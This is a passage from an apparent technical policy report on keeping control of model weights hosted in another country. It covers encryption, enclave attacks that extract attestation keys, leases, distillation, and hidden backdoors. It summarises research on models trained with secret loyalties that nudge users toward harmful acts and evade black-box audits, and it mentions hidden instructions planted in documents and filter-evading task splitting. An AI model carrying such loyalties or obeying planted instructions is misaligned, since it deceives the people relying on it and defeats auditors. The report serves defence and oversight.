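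Multiparty computation takes less computing time but sends far more data. In 2023 the system PUMA, which splits the calculation among three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. SIGMA, from 2024, hides prompts from the model's owner and weights from the user. One pass through a model with 7 to 13 billion weights took 23 to 38 seconds, and the two parties exchanged 12 to 19 gigabytes. That time excludes preparation, in which a dealer must supply 255 to 419 gigabytes of random key material for each query. *FuseFSS* (2026), which replaces SIGMA's protocols for the non-linear steps, also counts this preparation separately.

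Das and colleagues project that a 70-billion-weight model would need about 115 seconds and 58 gigabytes of traffic per token with SIGMA's method, plus 1.4 terabytes of key material. Sending 58 gigabytes between A and B would take 46 seconds at 10 gigabits a second and 77 minutes at 100 megabits a second, and faster chips would not shorten either time. Across all the methods, they estimate that a model of this size would run between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower.

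They also found no conventional system that had run a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) with more than 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. One system has handled 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey of cryptographic tools for AI by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, concludes that overhead has confined multiparty computation to a narrow set of uses, and that enclaves add much less overhead wherever people are willing to trust the hardware.

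### A veto over every answer

If the speed were acceptable and the operator in B ran the model on weights encrypted with the developer's key, every answer would come out encrypted with the same key. The operator would have to send each answer to the developer in A, which could decrypt it or refuse. The developer would thus control every answer, not just each start and each renewal of a lease.

This veto takes effect immediately, whereas a 24-hour lease can give the operator up to another day of service. The operator would also have no stop command to block or clock to slow down. But any failure of the cable or the developer's systems would also end the service immediately, and a customer on an isolated network could not use the model at all.

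The developer does not have to take part in every step. Some systems save computation by having the key holder decrypt intermediate results, process them and encrypt them again. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that one 103-token example took 6,683 seconds with this kind of help. In that work, the server could read the model and only the input was secret. If the weights were encrypted instead, the developer in A would have to respond many times per token and would see intermediate values computed from a patient's record. Kanpak and Unat found that having the key holder do nothing but choose each token saved 2.2% of the server's time, but kept the key holder online for 4.72 hours to produce 16 tokens. If the server chose the tokens, the developer would not be needed until the answer was complete.

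With a single key, the developer can read every answer it decrypts. *SONNI* (2025) describes a way to prevent this with two keys. The user encrypts the prompt with one key, and the developer encrypts the weights with another. The result is encrypted with both, so each party has to contribute a partial decryption, and the developer's contribution alone reveals nothing. The hospital, as the user, would finish the decryption itself. Several owners could also share the model's key, as in *Collaborative Homomorphic Computation on Data Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2019). But a developer that cannot read the answers could not refuse to decrypt a dangerous one because of its content, although it could still refuse particular customers or count their requests.

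A dishonest operator could also trick the developer into decrypting the weights. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol, and *Cerium* (2025) points out that homomorphic encryption does not verify that the server did the right calculation. The operator could therefore submit a block of encrypted weights and claim that it was an answer. If the developer decrypted it with its own key and returned only one token from a vocabulary of 128,256, the operator would learn at most 17 bits. Extracting the example model's 140 gigabytes this way would take about 66 billion tokens. The two-key arrangement is much more exposed, because an operator working with a dishonest user could have whole blocks decrypted. Each block holds up to 32,768 weights, so about two million blocks would be enough to recover all 70 billion.

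The developer could demand a mathematical proof that each result came from the agreed calculation. Such proofs exist, but Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which one took about a minute for an unencrypted network with only 18 million weights.

CKKS carries an additional risk because its decrypted numbers still contain traces of the noise, and an attacker who sees enough of them can work out the secret key. Kanpak and Unat avoid this attack because their user never returns a decrypted result to the server. In the running example, the users who receive the answers may be working with the operator, so the developer would have to hide the noise, for instance by adding random errors before releasing the answers.

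All this invites comparison with serving the model from A in the ordinary way, which gives the developer the same veto.

| | Served from A | Enclave in B, 24-hour lease | Encrypted weights in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are readable | Developer's machines | Inside the enclave | Nowhere in B |
| Service after the developer refuses | Ends at once | Up to 24 hours | Ends at once |
| Who can read the answers | Developer and user | Depends on the software | Developer and user, or only the user with two keys |
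| Speed | Normal | Slightly lower | Thousands of times lower |

With homomorphic encryption, B would run the calculation and pay for the electricity, but it would still depend on A just as much. Using two keys would also keep prompts and answers secret from the developer, which ordinary service from A does not do. If a law in B required only that the data be processed inside the country, an enclave could meet that requirement at a small fraction of the cost.

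### Program obfuscation

The developer would not need to be online if it could build its conditions into the model and give the operator a program that the operator could run but not understand or alter. Cryptographers call this technique program obfuscation. The program would take readable questions and give readable answers, while the weights and a filter for dangerous requests stayed hidden inside it. Unlike an enclave, it would not need a special chip.

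Researchers have proved that the strongest form of obfuscation is impossible for some programs, so they study a weaker form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This does not directly guarantee that any particular secret, such as a set of weights, stays hidden. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard for Low-T-Depth Quantum Circuits* (2025) describes a method that works in principle. It searches all programs of the given size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that always gives the same outputs as the original. Two equivalent programs of the same size therefore produce the same obfuscated version. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with program size, so the search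 is infeasible even for small programs.

Theorists have found methods that avoid this search, but none is close to running a neural network of useful size. Obfuscation is also more powerful than fully homomorphic encryption, because cryptographers can use the first to build the second. There is therefore little reason to expect obfuscation to need less computation.

Even perfect obfuscation could not replace a lease, because the operator could copy the obfuscated program like any other file and run every copy. If the program had a limit of 1,000 answers, the operator could restore the original file after the thousandth. An expiry date, like a lease, would be unreliable without a trustworthy clock. The developer could build in rules about which questions the program answers, but could not limit how often or for how long it runs unless the program also had trusted hardware or a connection to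 A.

Vendors and researchers also use "obfuscation" for weaker methods that shuffle or rescale the weights so that a stolen copy does not work directly. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) tests methods of this kind in which a GPU works on altered weights and an enclave corrects the results. They run at practical speeds, but Das and colleagues mention a 2026 attack that recovered weights from a shuffling defence. They also depend on an enclave, so an operator who can break into the hardware in B could undo the obfuscation.

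## What a custodian with physical access can break

Every practical way of running the model in B relies on an enclave, and the operator owns the machine that contains it. He can open the case, attach instruments to the circuit board and, if he ruins one server, try again on the next. The risk to the developer in A depends on the operator's equipment, skill and patience.

### Three grades of custodian

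A dishonest administrator works only through software. He has full rights over the host and can copy anything in ordinary memory. Chipmakers designed enclaves to stop this kind of attacker, and the protections should hold as long as the software has no gaps, such as the Kubernetes command line that Schambach and colleagues described.

A company with a hardware laboratory can also tap the wiring, swap components and spend weeks on one machine. A state can do all this and open the chips themselves, with no deadline. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out protection against attackers at this level, whose expertise they judge to be years ahead of public knowledge. Such attackers normally have to break into a data centre first, but the government of B would already have physical access if it were the custodian.

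| Protection | Dishonest administrator | Company with a laboratory | State with chip-analysis facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files, if the key never leaves A | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Encryption of main memory | Holds, barring software flaws | Leaks keys | Leaks keys |
| Attestation | Holds, barring software flaws | Fails once the company extracts a signing key | Fails |
| GPU firewall and packaging | Holds, barring software flaws | No public break, but a forged attestation avoids both | Unknown; safer to assume failure |
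| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The GPU entry in the last column is a judgement, because no public experiment appears to settle it. Probing the memory inside a GPU's package would probably destroy the chip, but a state with a hall full of GPUs can sacrifice some while it learns. It might also recover the private key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU. NVIDIA's assurance that no software can read this key does not rule out extracting it by physically examining the chip, for example with a microscope.

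### A tap on the memory wires

The evidence for the middle column is much better. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) attacked current Intel and AMD enclaves by recording the traffic between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to memory, so a recording should be useless to anyone without the key.

Chuang and colleagues used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the server and passes a copy of the signals to a recorder. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves often dismissed physical attacks as something only expensive laboratories could do. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and secondhand parts, using an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that captures digital signals, as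 the recorder. A skilled hobbyist therefore has enough ability to count as a middle-grade custodian.

The interposer could record only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs many to enable its enclaves. The researchers therefore also had to control the operating system, so that the data they wanted passed through that channel while they were recording. A burglar would struggle to arrange this, but the operator in B already controls the building and has administrator rights.

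### How encrypted memory gives away a key

Intel's server enclaves encrypt their memory with AES in XTS mode, which is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Suppose an enclave stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, where "yes" always becomes 7C and "no" always becomes E9 (real blocks are 16 bytes long). An observer who learns that 7C means "yes" can read every later answer without having the key or breaking AES.

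The custodian has in effect compiled a dictionary, which works only where the data can take few values. A 16-byte block of model weights holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list, so recording the encrypted weights as they pass would not reveal them. A cryptographic key also has too many possible values to list, but programs often handle one in small pieces.

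For example, a program needs a secret number to sign a message digitally. A common method is to cut this number into short pieces and use each piece to choose an entry from a small table. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number takes 64 choices. The observer sees the encrypted entries when the program fills the table and recognises them when the program reads them back. The order of the choices reveals the secret number, which the observer can use to calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues needed to record only one signing operation to obtain an Intel attestation key.

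AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, can hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because earlier attackers had used software to exploit leaks from it. The feature cannot hide the signals on the wires to memory from someone with physical access. Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code was written so that its timing would not reveal the key, but this does not protect the key from someone who can observe the memory.

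### One stolen signing key and every key broker

The researchers forged attestations using a key they extracted from an Intel server. On such a server, a small enclave holds a key certified by Intel and uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Both TDX and the older Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects single programs, depend on this key. The server had Intel's UpToDate status, so a key holder who required current security updates would have accepted it. With the extracted key, the team could certify its own signing keys and produce a valid report about any software, whether or not it was running in an enclave.

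A key broker can check a distant machine only through what it receives over the network. Suppose the operator in B has extracted the attestation key from one server. On an unprotected computer, he answers the broker's challenge with a report that contains the right random number, the approved measurement and a transport key he made himself. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to Intel, and Intel has not revoked them because nobody has reported a theft. The broker therefore encrypts the model's key with the operator's transport key. He decrypts the model's key and uses it to decrypt the weight files, which are already on his disks.

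The attack works whether the broker is in A, in B or in a third country, and however carefully its code was written. The operator can attack a spare server bought for the purpose, without touching the ones that run the model. Splitting the model's key among several holders does not help if they all rely on the same kind of attestation report. Under Forethought's plan, six governments could agree in good faith to release a key to what they believe is an approved enclave, and unknowingly send their shares to a thief.

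Demanding a second report from the GPU did not stop the attack either. Chuang and colleagues presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. The GPU's report covers only the GPU, so the broker relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to show that the two are in the same computer. The researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, call this virtual machine the "trust anchor" of NVIDIA's system. Once they could forge the virtual machine's report, the GPU's report could not show where the work was running.

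The researchers demonstrated this on dstack, a software kit from Phala Network for running programs in TDX virtual machines. One application built on it hosts programmers' notebooks, and another is a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any enclave protection.

An attacker may not need to forge anything. The team also attacked Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, which gives all its participating servers the same master key and relies on SGX to hide it. They took one server's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key, without touching Intel's attestation key. If the developer in A used one decryption key for every site abroad, a leak at any site would expose the files at all of them. With separate keys, a leaked key would expose only one site's files, but every site's files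 decrypt to the same weights, so a thief would still need only one site's key and files.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and the GPU

Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers, but against DDR4, the older generation of server memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Georgia Tech, Purdue | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik |
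| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the device does | Records traffic | Redirects traffic | Records traffic |
| Cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Enclaves attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap is the direct predecessor of TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack extracted the key SGX uses for attestation. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that this took 45 minutes or less.

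Battering RAM is cheaper and more intrusive. According to the researchers' description in The Hacker News (2025), its device behaves like ordinary memory until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then alter the encrypted data or restore an old version of it. Intel says this lets the attacker read and write anywhere in memory protected by SGX. The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software but that the underlying hardware remained vulnerable.

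Some newer Intel processors have an integrity mode that checks memory for tampering. Intel recommends it against redirection attacks such as Battering RAM. It offers no obvious help against TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic without changing it.

All three attacks target the processor's memory, but a running model's weights are in the GPU's memory, which the H100 does not encrypt. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) contradicts *CloakLM* by saying that the later B100 does, but its researchers had no access to a B100 in confidential mode. *CloakLM* cites the Hermes attack, which reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording traffic between the processor and GPU. Confidential mode encrypts this traffic, so Hermes mainly shows what an operator could do to accelerators without an enclave.

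The most relevant recent result on GPUs, *GPUBreach* (2026), uses Rowhammer instead of a tap. In Rowhammer, rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in the neighboring rows. An attacker who was allowed to run programs on a GPU used this to gain access to all of the GPU's memory, including other people's data. In one test, another program carried out 1,000 key exchanges, keeping each private key in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds. The attacker recovered 44 of the keys.

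The attack was difficult mainly because those keys were short-lived. Copying the whole memory took more than ten seconds, so the attacker had to guess where each key would appear. Model weights stay in place for weeks, so an attacker with the same access would have time to copy them. But the test used a desktop or workstation GPU, and there appears to be no public case of anyone reading weights out of a data-centre GPU in confidential mode.

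### What the chipmakers promise

Neither manufacturer disputes the findings. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that such attacks are outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that it had said so in 2021. It describes the protection against someone with physical access as "limited" for confidentiality and absent for integrity. It therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends this position to DDR5 systems through the Xeon 6 generation. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

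This is a reasonable answer for a customer who rents servers from a cloud company it trusts. Such a customer mainly fears hackers, other tenants and the occasional corrupt employee. The enclave deals with software attacks, and the company's staff, guards and cameras deal with physical ones. The company itself has little reason to tamper with the hardware, because getting caught would lose it far more business than one customer's data is worth.

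For the developer in A, the staff are the threat. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say confidential inference is meant to protect the weights without the model's owner "needing to trust" the company that hosts them. Intel's and AMD's encryption does not remove the need for that trust. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in the services they attacked. Those services had adopted enclaves to avoid trusting operators, but the enclaves were designed to rely on operators for physical security.

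Products and research designs built on these chips, including NVIDIA's blueprint, inherit the exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of large models, excludes memory taps and swapped GPUs from its threat model. A developer could follow every recommendation in such documents and still have no protection against physical attacks by the operator. The threat models state this openly, but a buyer who reads only that the host cannot see the weights will miss it.

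### Between a forged report and a stolen model

Nobody has publicly demonstrated the theft of a frontier model's weights by these methods. The experiments showed that an attacker with cheap equipment can extract keys from current processors, forge Intel attestations, and pass NVIDIA's check with unprotected workloads. Only a small inference is needed to conclude that an operator could use these methods to get a model's key. If a broker releases the key to any machine with a valid report, an operator who can produce valid reports can get it.

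Real deployments may have further checks. The broker might accept only particular machines or addresses, a person might have to approve each new server, or the vendor's staff might visit the site. Outsiders can't judge whether a forged report would be enough to obtain a key, because Google and other developers that place models on customers' hardware have published too little about how they release keys.

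Hardware could also close this route if it let the developer send the key straight to an enclave on the accelerator, because a forged report from the main processor would then not help the operator. NVIDIA's current GPUs still depend on the processor's enclave. Even if they did not, the developer would rely entirely on the GPU's own keys and packaging, and no independent team seems to have tested these against a physical attack.

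### Approved chips and proof of location

Since TEE.fail was published, some services have begun to check which machine they are dealing with as well as what it runs. Each processor has its own certificate, and in one method the broker refuses any certificate that is not on an approved list, so a server in an unknown laboratory can no longer obtain a key. Intel similarly suggests that machine owners show which certificates are theirs, so that customers can judge how well those owners guard their buildings.

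Relying on the list means assuming that every chip on it is in a safe place. In the running example, the approved chips are in the operator's data centre, so he can attack one of them. The list does prevent him from working in private on a spare machine. He would have to take a listed server out of service and bring it back, and the developer might notice the gap. But servers go down for repairs often enough that one more absence would be little evidence of an attack.

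The other method is proof of location. Several blockchain services are introducing checks that an enclave is running in a known cloud company's data centre, according to Chuang and colleagues. A cruder check relies on the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A machine that answers a trusted beacon within one millisecond is therefore at most 100 kilometres away. This check could stop an operator from moving the servers to another country, but it could not show who had physical access to them. A thief with an extracted signing key could also use it in a computer at the approved location.

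Both checks help a customer who trusts some buildings and not others. A developer who distrusts the building in B learns from them only that the machine is there.

### Enclosures and inspectors

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the hardware with sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires, and erases the keys if anyone cuts or drills through it. Banks use small devices of this kind to guard their most important keys. For a model, the enclosure would have to contain everything that handles readable weights, including the GPUs and their main processors, and still let out several kilowatts of heat. Technicians could not replace a faulty memory module without causing the enclosure to erase the keys.

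The design also assumes that the attacker cannot first find a way past the sensors. A company might have to succeed on the one enclosure it has, whereas a state could buy or seize several to practise on, or interfere with the sensors' power supply. *AI Security Priorities*, which uses rankings by leaders in industry, government and civil society, places a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the ten most important tasks in AI security, and confidential computing fourth. The task is to "design and build" such a module, so a developer cannot yet buy one.

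Instead of using sensors, the developer could post inspectors who live near the data centre and can enter at any hour. They would make it hard to attach an interposer unnoticed, especially if they controlled the doors and watched every repair. But this protection depends on the government of B, which can bribe, threaten or expel the inspectors. Expulsion would clearly warn the developer, who would then refuse to renew the lease, but with a 24-hour lease the model could stay in memory for almost another day. WireTap needed at most 45 minutes to extract its key, so a prepared operator would have time to attack the running machines. Inspectors would be useful only if they could erase the weights themselves before they left.

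### Randomised encryption and scattered weights

Mixing a fresh value into the encryption every time the processor writes to memory would address the weakness behind TEE.fail. "Yes" would then look different each time, so an observer could not build a dictionary. Intel's earlier SGX enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption of this kind, but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped it on servers to protect as much as a terabyte. The fresh values take up space and the processor has to check them on each access, so the overhead grows with the amount of protected memory.

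Chuang and colleagues call for research on combining strong encryption with large memories. Existing servers would not benefit, because Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption circuits in chips it has already sold. The researchers therefore expect interposers to remain useful to attackers for the foreseeable future. New chips with such encryption would greatly help the developer in A, who would have to trust the manufacturer but nobody in the building. They would not protect against a state that opens the processor or reads the GPU's memory inside its package.

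*CloakLM* scatters the weights across GPU memory, which does not protect them from an operator who controls the hypervisor or forges an attestation. An operator who uses a forged attestation to get the model's decryption key can decrypt the weight files in their normal order, without reading GPU memory.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built sites that meet Security Level 5, the standard for withstanding attacks by the most capable states. Engineers would divide the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, hardware links that physically carry data in only one direction. A compromised part that receives data through a diode could not send anything back along the same link.

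The parts would communicate by formally verified protocols, meaning that engineers have proved mathematically that the design obeys its specification. The circuits would be verified the same way, and each component would have only the functions it needs, which leaves fewer places for flaws. But a proof covers only the behaviour that the specification describes, so it does not protect against memory taps if the specification leaves them out.

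RAND argues that such centres are possible now with proven technology, and urges stakeholders to start on detailed designs and prototypes. The centres would be very inconvenient, with few outside connections, software that stays fixed, and tight limits on who may enter. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not expect them to suit ordinary services. A hospital in B that wants frequent model updates would be a poor fit.

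Restricted entry also fits the running example poorly, because someone has to control who enters. If the operator in B guards the doors, the person who poses the greatest threat already has access. If the developer's own staff guard them, the operator supplies only land and electricity, and the arrangement resembles one of A's data centres located in B. A security firm from a third country could control entry instead, but both sides would have to trust it, and B's police could still force their way in.

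Many of the data centres still to be built will have neither arrangement. IAPS, an AI policy research institute, warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Energy shortages and slow permitting at home will push many of them outside the West, where IAPS considers them especially vulnerable. It adds that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start than to add later. A developer negotiating with an operator in B therefore has the most influence over the building before construction begins.

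### A loss that nobody can reverse

Manufacturers and key holders can recover from most of the failures in this chain. Intel can revoke a stolen attestation key once it learns of the theft. A key broker can change its policy, and the developer can encrypt the weight files again with a new key. These measures don't affect weights that the operator has already decrypted and saved. That copy will run on any suitable hardware without attestation or a lease. According to *CloakLM*, a thief can reuse the model, retrain it or sell its services at negligible additional cost.

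The developer may not know about the theft. The operator can keep the original servers running, renew the lease every hour and pay his bills while a second copy runs elsewhere. If the developer later refuses a renewal, the official service in B stops and the operator switches to the copy.

Because one success is enough, small risks add up quickly. Suppose the developer places the same model at 20 sites abroad, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, independently of the others. Over three years, the chance that at least one site loses them is

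1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

These risks would be less independent if an operator repeated the same attack at several sites or if all the chips shared a flaw.

After a theft, the key holder can never regain control of the stolen model, and the only remedy is for the model to become obsolete. It won't improve unless the thief can improve it, and the developer can withhold the next version. If newer models will soon make it obsolete, the developer may accept the risk of theft. The same risk would be reckless for a model with dangerous capabilities, because those remain dangerous after better models appear.

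## Who controls what the model does once it runs

Even if the enclave in B works as intended and keeps the weights from the operator, control over the model's behaviour is divided. The developer in A decides which software may run the model, because the key broker releases the key only to software with an approved measurement. The operator and its customers decide what to send the model and what to do with its answers.

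### What the developer can fix in advance

The developer can build much of the model's behaviour into the measured software, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the software places before every request), the filters that block some requests and answers, and the rules about which records to keep and where to send them. The weights are too large to be part of the program. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the enclave loads the weights after it starts, computes their hash and stops if the hash is not the expected one.

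Suppose the approved software has a filter that rates the danger of each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.80. A ministry in B complains that the filter blocks too many legitimate questions, so the operator raises the threshold and restarts the server. The measurements below are invented.

| | Approved software | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Filter threshold | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Measurement begins with | 3F9A | C27D |
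| Key broker | Releases the key | Refuses |
| Operator in B has | A working model | Encrypted files |

Editing the settings file without a restart would not help the operator, because the filter is already running in protected memory. But the hardware must also measure the threshold. If the program read the threshold from an ordinary file after starting, the operator could change it without changing the measurement.

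*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) avoids this gap by putting a public filter and its settings into one measured program that handles all input to and output from a private AI agent. For each request, the enclave signs a hash of the question and the answer. Users can then verify, without seeing the agent, that an answer passed through the filter, but the proof would be equally valid if the filter missed things it should catch.

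The developer also has to decide whether customers may fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). It can leave out any training function, or accept only additional weights that it has signed. It could also let a hospital train the model inside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress a model and sign the hashes of both versions, so that others can trace one to the other. They suggest that the same step could cover fine-tuning. The signature would show where the new version came from, but not how it behaves. In *Beyond Training*, a review of 20 ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) warns that fine-tuning removes safeguards inside the model, such as the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude. Controls outside the model, such as a filter, can survive fine-tuning.

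### What the users in B still decide

Measured software handles a permitted request the same way whatever its purpose. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system in which a public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications. The enclave signs a record of the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the application, so an auditor can later check that nobody substituted another model or altered the score. Bicakci stresses that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

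The model's output depends heavily on the documents it receives. An agency employee could give it an application with pages missing, and an applicant could hide instructions to the model in white text. Bicakci's design records a hash of the original file, removes hidden content and notes anything suspicious. This can expose tampering, but it cannot show that a document is true. If a ministry in B gave the model an invented police file, the model would use it as if it were real.

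Tools raise a similar problem. A model may be able to call programs that search files, send email or run commands. *KNOX* (2026) describes an enclave that turns the user's instruction into a signed list of permitted tools, files and resources, with conditions for stopping. A model told to summarise a report could then not send email. But a tool outside the enclave does whatever its owner programmed it to do. If the operator in B connected a tool called "update record" to a system that cancels residence permits, the software in the enclave could check only the tool's name, not what the tool does.

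Once an answer leaves the enclave, it is ordinary text. The ministry can act on it, edit it or pass it on. A signed record would expose the editing only if someone asked to see the record.

### Divided tasks and substitute models

Users can also divide a forbidden task into requests that look harmless. Suppose the developer forbids using the model to identify critics of the government. A ministry could ask it to do four things in separate sessions:

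- extract names and places from a collection of online posts
- rate the tone of each post towards a new tax
- match two lists of names that have different spellings
- write a formula that sorts a table by two columns

The ministry then joins the results in a spreadsheet. No single request looks harmful, so a filter that checks them one at a time would not catch them, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block ordinary office work. Software that tracked each customer's requests might detect the pattern, but the ministry could spread the requests over many accounts, which Ansari lists among the threats from users, or send some to a different model.

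Someone can also record a model's answers to many prompts and train another model to reproduce them, which is called distillation. The operator in B would not get the developer's weights this way, but he might get a substitute that needs no key. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-weight model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model, which is some 20 times as large. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics examination, compared with 79.8% for R1. However, training examples are easy to check in mathematics, and DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning. The developer in A could set the measured software to return only final answers, which would make distillation less effective.

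Passing on a narrow habit takes much less text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained a new behaviour into a 70-billion-weight Llama model using 6,000 conversations produced by a Claude model, only half of which showed the behaviour. This measures how well a habit transfers, not general ability.

Gathering a large collection of answers takes time. A set of 800,000 examples with 5,000 tokens each would total 4 billion tokens, and a server producing 2,000 tokens a second across all users would need 23 days to generate it. The developer could limit the tokens per lease, but a busy hospital may need as many as an operator collecting answers. If users' connections end inside the enclave, the operator cannot read the hospital's answers, but he can sign up as a customer and collect his own. Any substitute he trains on them stays in B after the lease ends, so the developer's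 power to stop the original model loses some of its value as the answers accumulate.

### Hidden behaviour in a sealed model

The arrangement is also risky for B. Its hospitals and ministries would rely on a model they cannot inspect, and the developer or the government of A may have an interest in the advice it gives. Someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A secret loyalty is broader and makes the model favour one party whenever it has the opportunity. The model might give B's trade negotiators slightly worse advice whenever A is on the other side. It would still pass attestation, because the loyalty is part of the approved weights.

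Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether outsiders could find a model's secret loyalty by talking to it. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one politician. The models did so in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger this behaviour, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the trigger conditions. Lamerton and Roger then tried five methods of questioning, with 30 attempts per method on each model. Auditors who did not know whom the model served found nothing, even when they knew what activated the loyalty.

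An auditor in B would suspect A from the start, which helps. When the auditors knew the politician's name, up to five replies in 30 revealed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger consider this low, but a patient auditor may need only a few confirmed cases. When they mixed the loyal conversations into more ordinary training data, at most one reply in 30 revealed the loyalty, although the models still acted on it in 56 to 65% of the conversations designed to trigger it. The search would also become very large if the beneficiary were someone unexpected. Trying 50 possible beneficiaries under 200 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations.

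*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, calls such black-box tests inadequate and says that white-box tests, which examine the model's internal workings, often find backdoors that black-box tests miss. The results in *AuditBench* are less clear-cut. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, one of them a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many different raw texts, raised this to 58.0%, and no white-box tool did as well. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then strongly trained not to confess it. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

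The best tools in *AuditBench* require the model to continue raw text or to finish a reply the auditor has begun, and an ordinary chat interface allows neither. The auditor in B would therefore need the developer to build these functions into the measured software.

White-box methods have done better at finding backdoors with a specific trigger:

- Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of the examples used to plant the backdoor, then searches them for likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Backdoors with varied responses are harder to find, so slanted trade advice might escape it.
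- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads the weights without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the method ranked part of the trigger first among all the tokens in the vocabulary. In eight models trained to evade it, traces of the trigger remained but no longer came out on top.
- Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the suspicious prompts, the top ten groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models. Random ordering scored about 0.02 or less. The test prompts included some that the researchers had chosen for being close to the triggers.

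All three methods need the model's files or its internal activity, which the enclave hides from B. Lamerton and Roger had some success finding the planted examples in the training data, but B would not have that data either.

B can limit the damage without inspecting the model. A ministry could put important questions to a second model from another country and require a person to approve every action. The operator could block all the server's connections except the one to the key broker. But if the developer's code is secret, even an encrypted lease renewal could carry patients' data to A. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the developer hide parts of its code if a checking program confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, such as addition and multiplication, and none that can send data out.

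### Agreed tests inside the enclave

An enclave can also let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the audit has four steps:

1. A new enclave starts and attests to its software.
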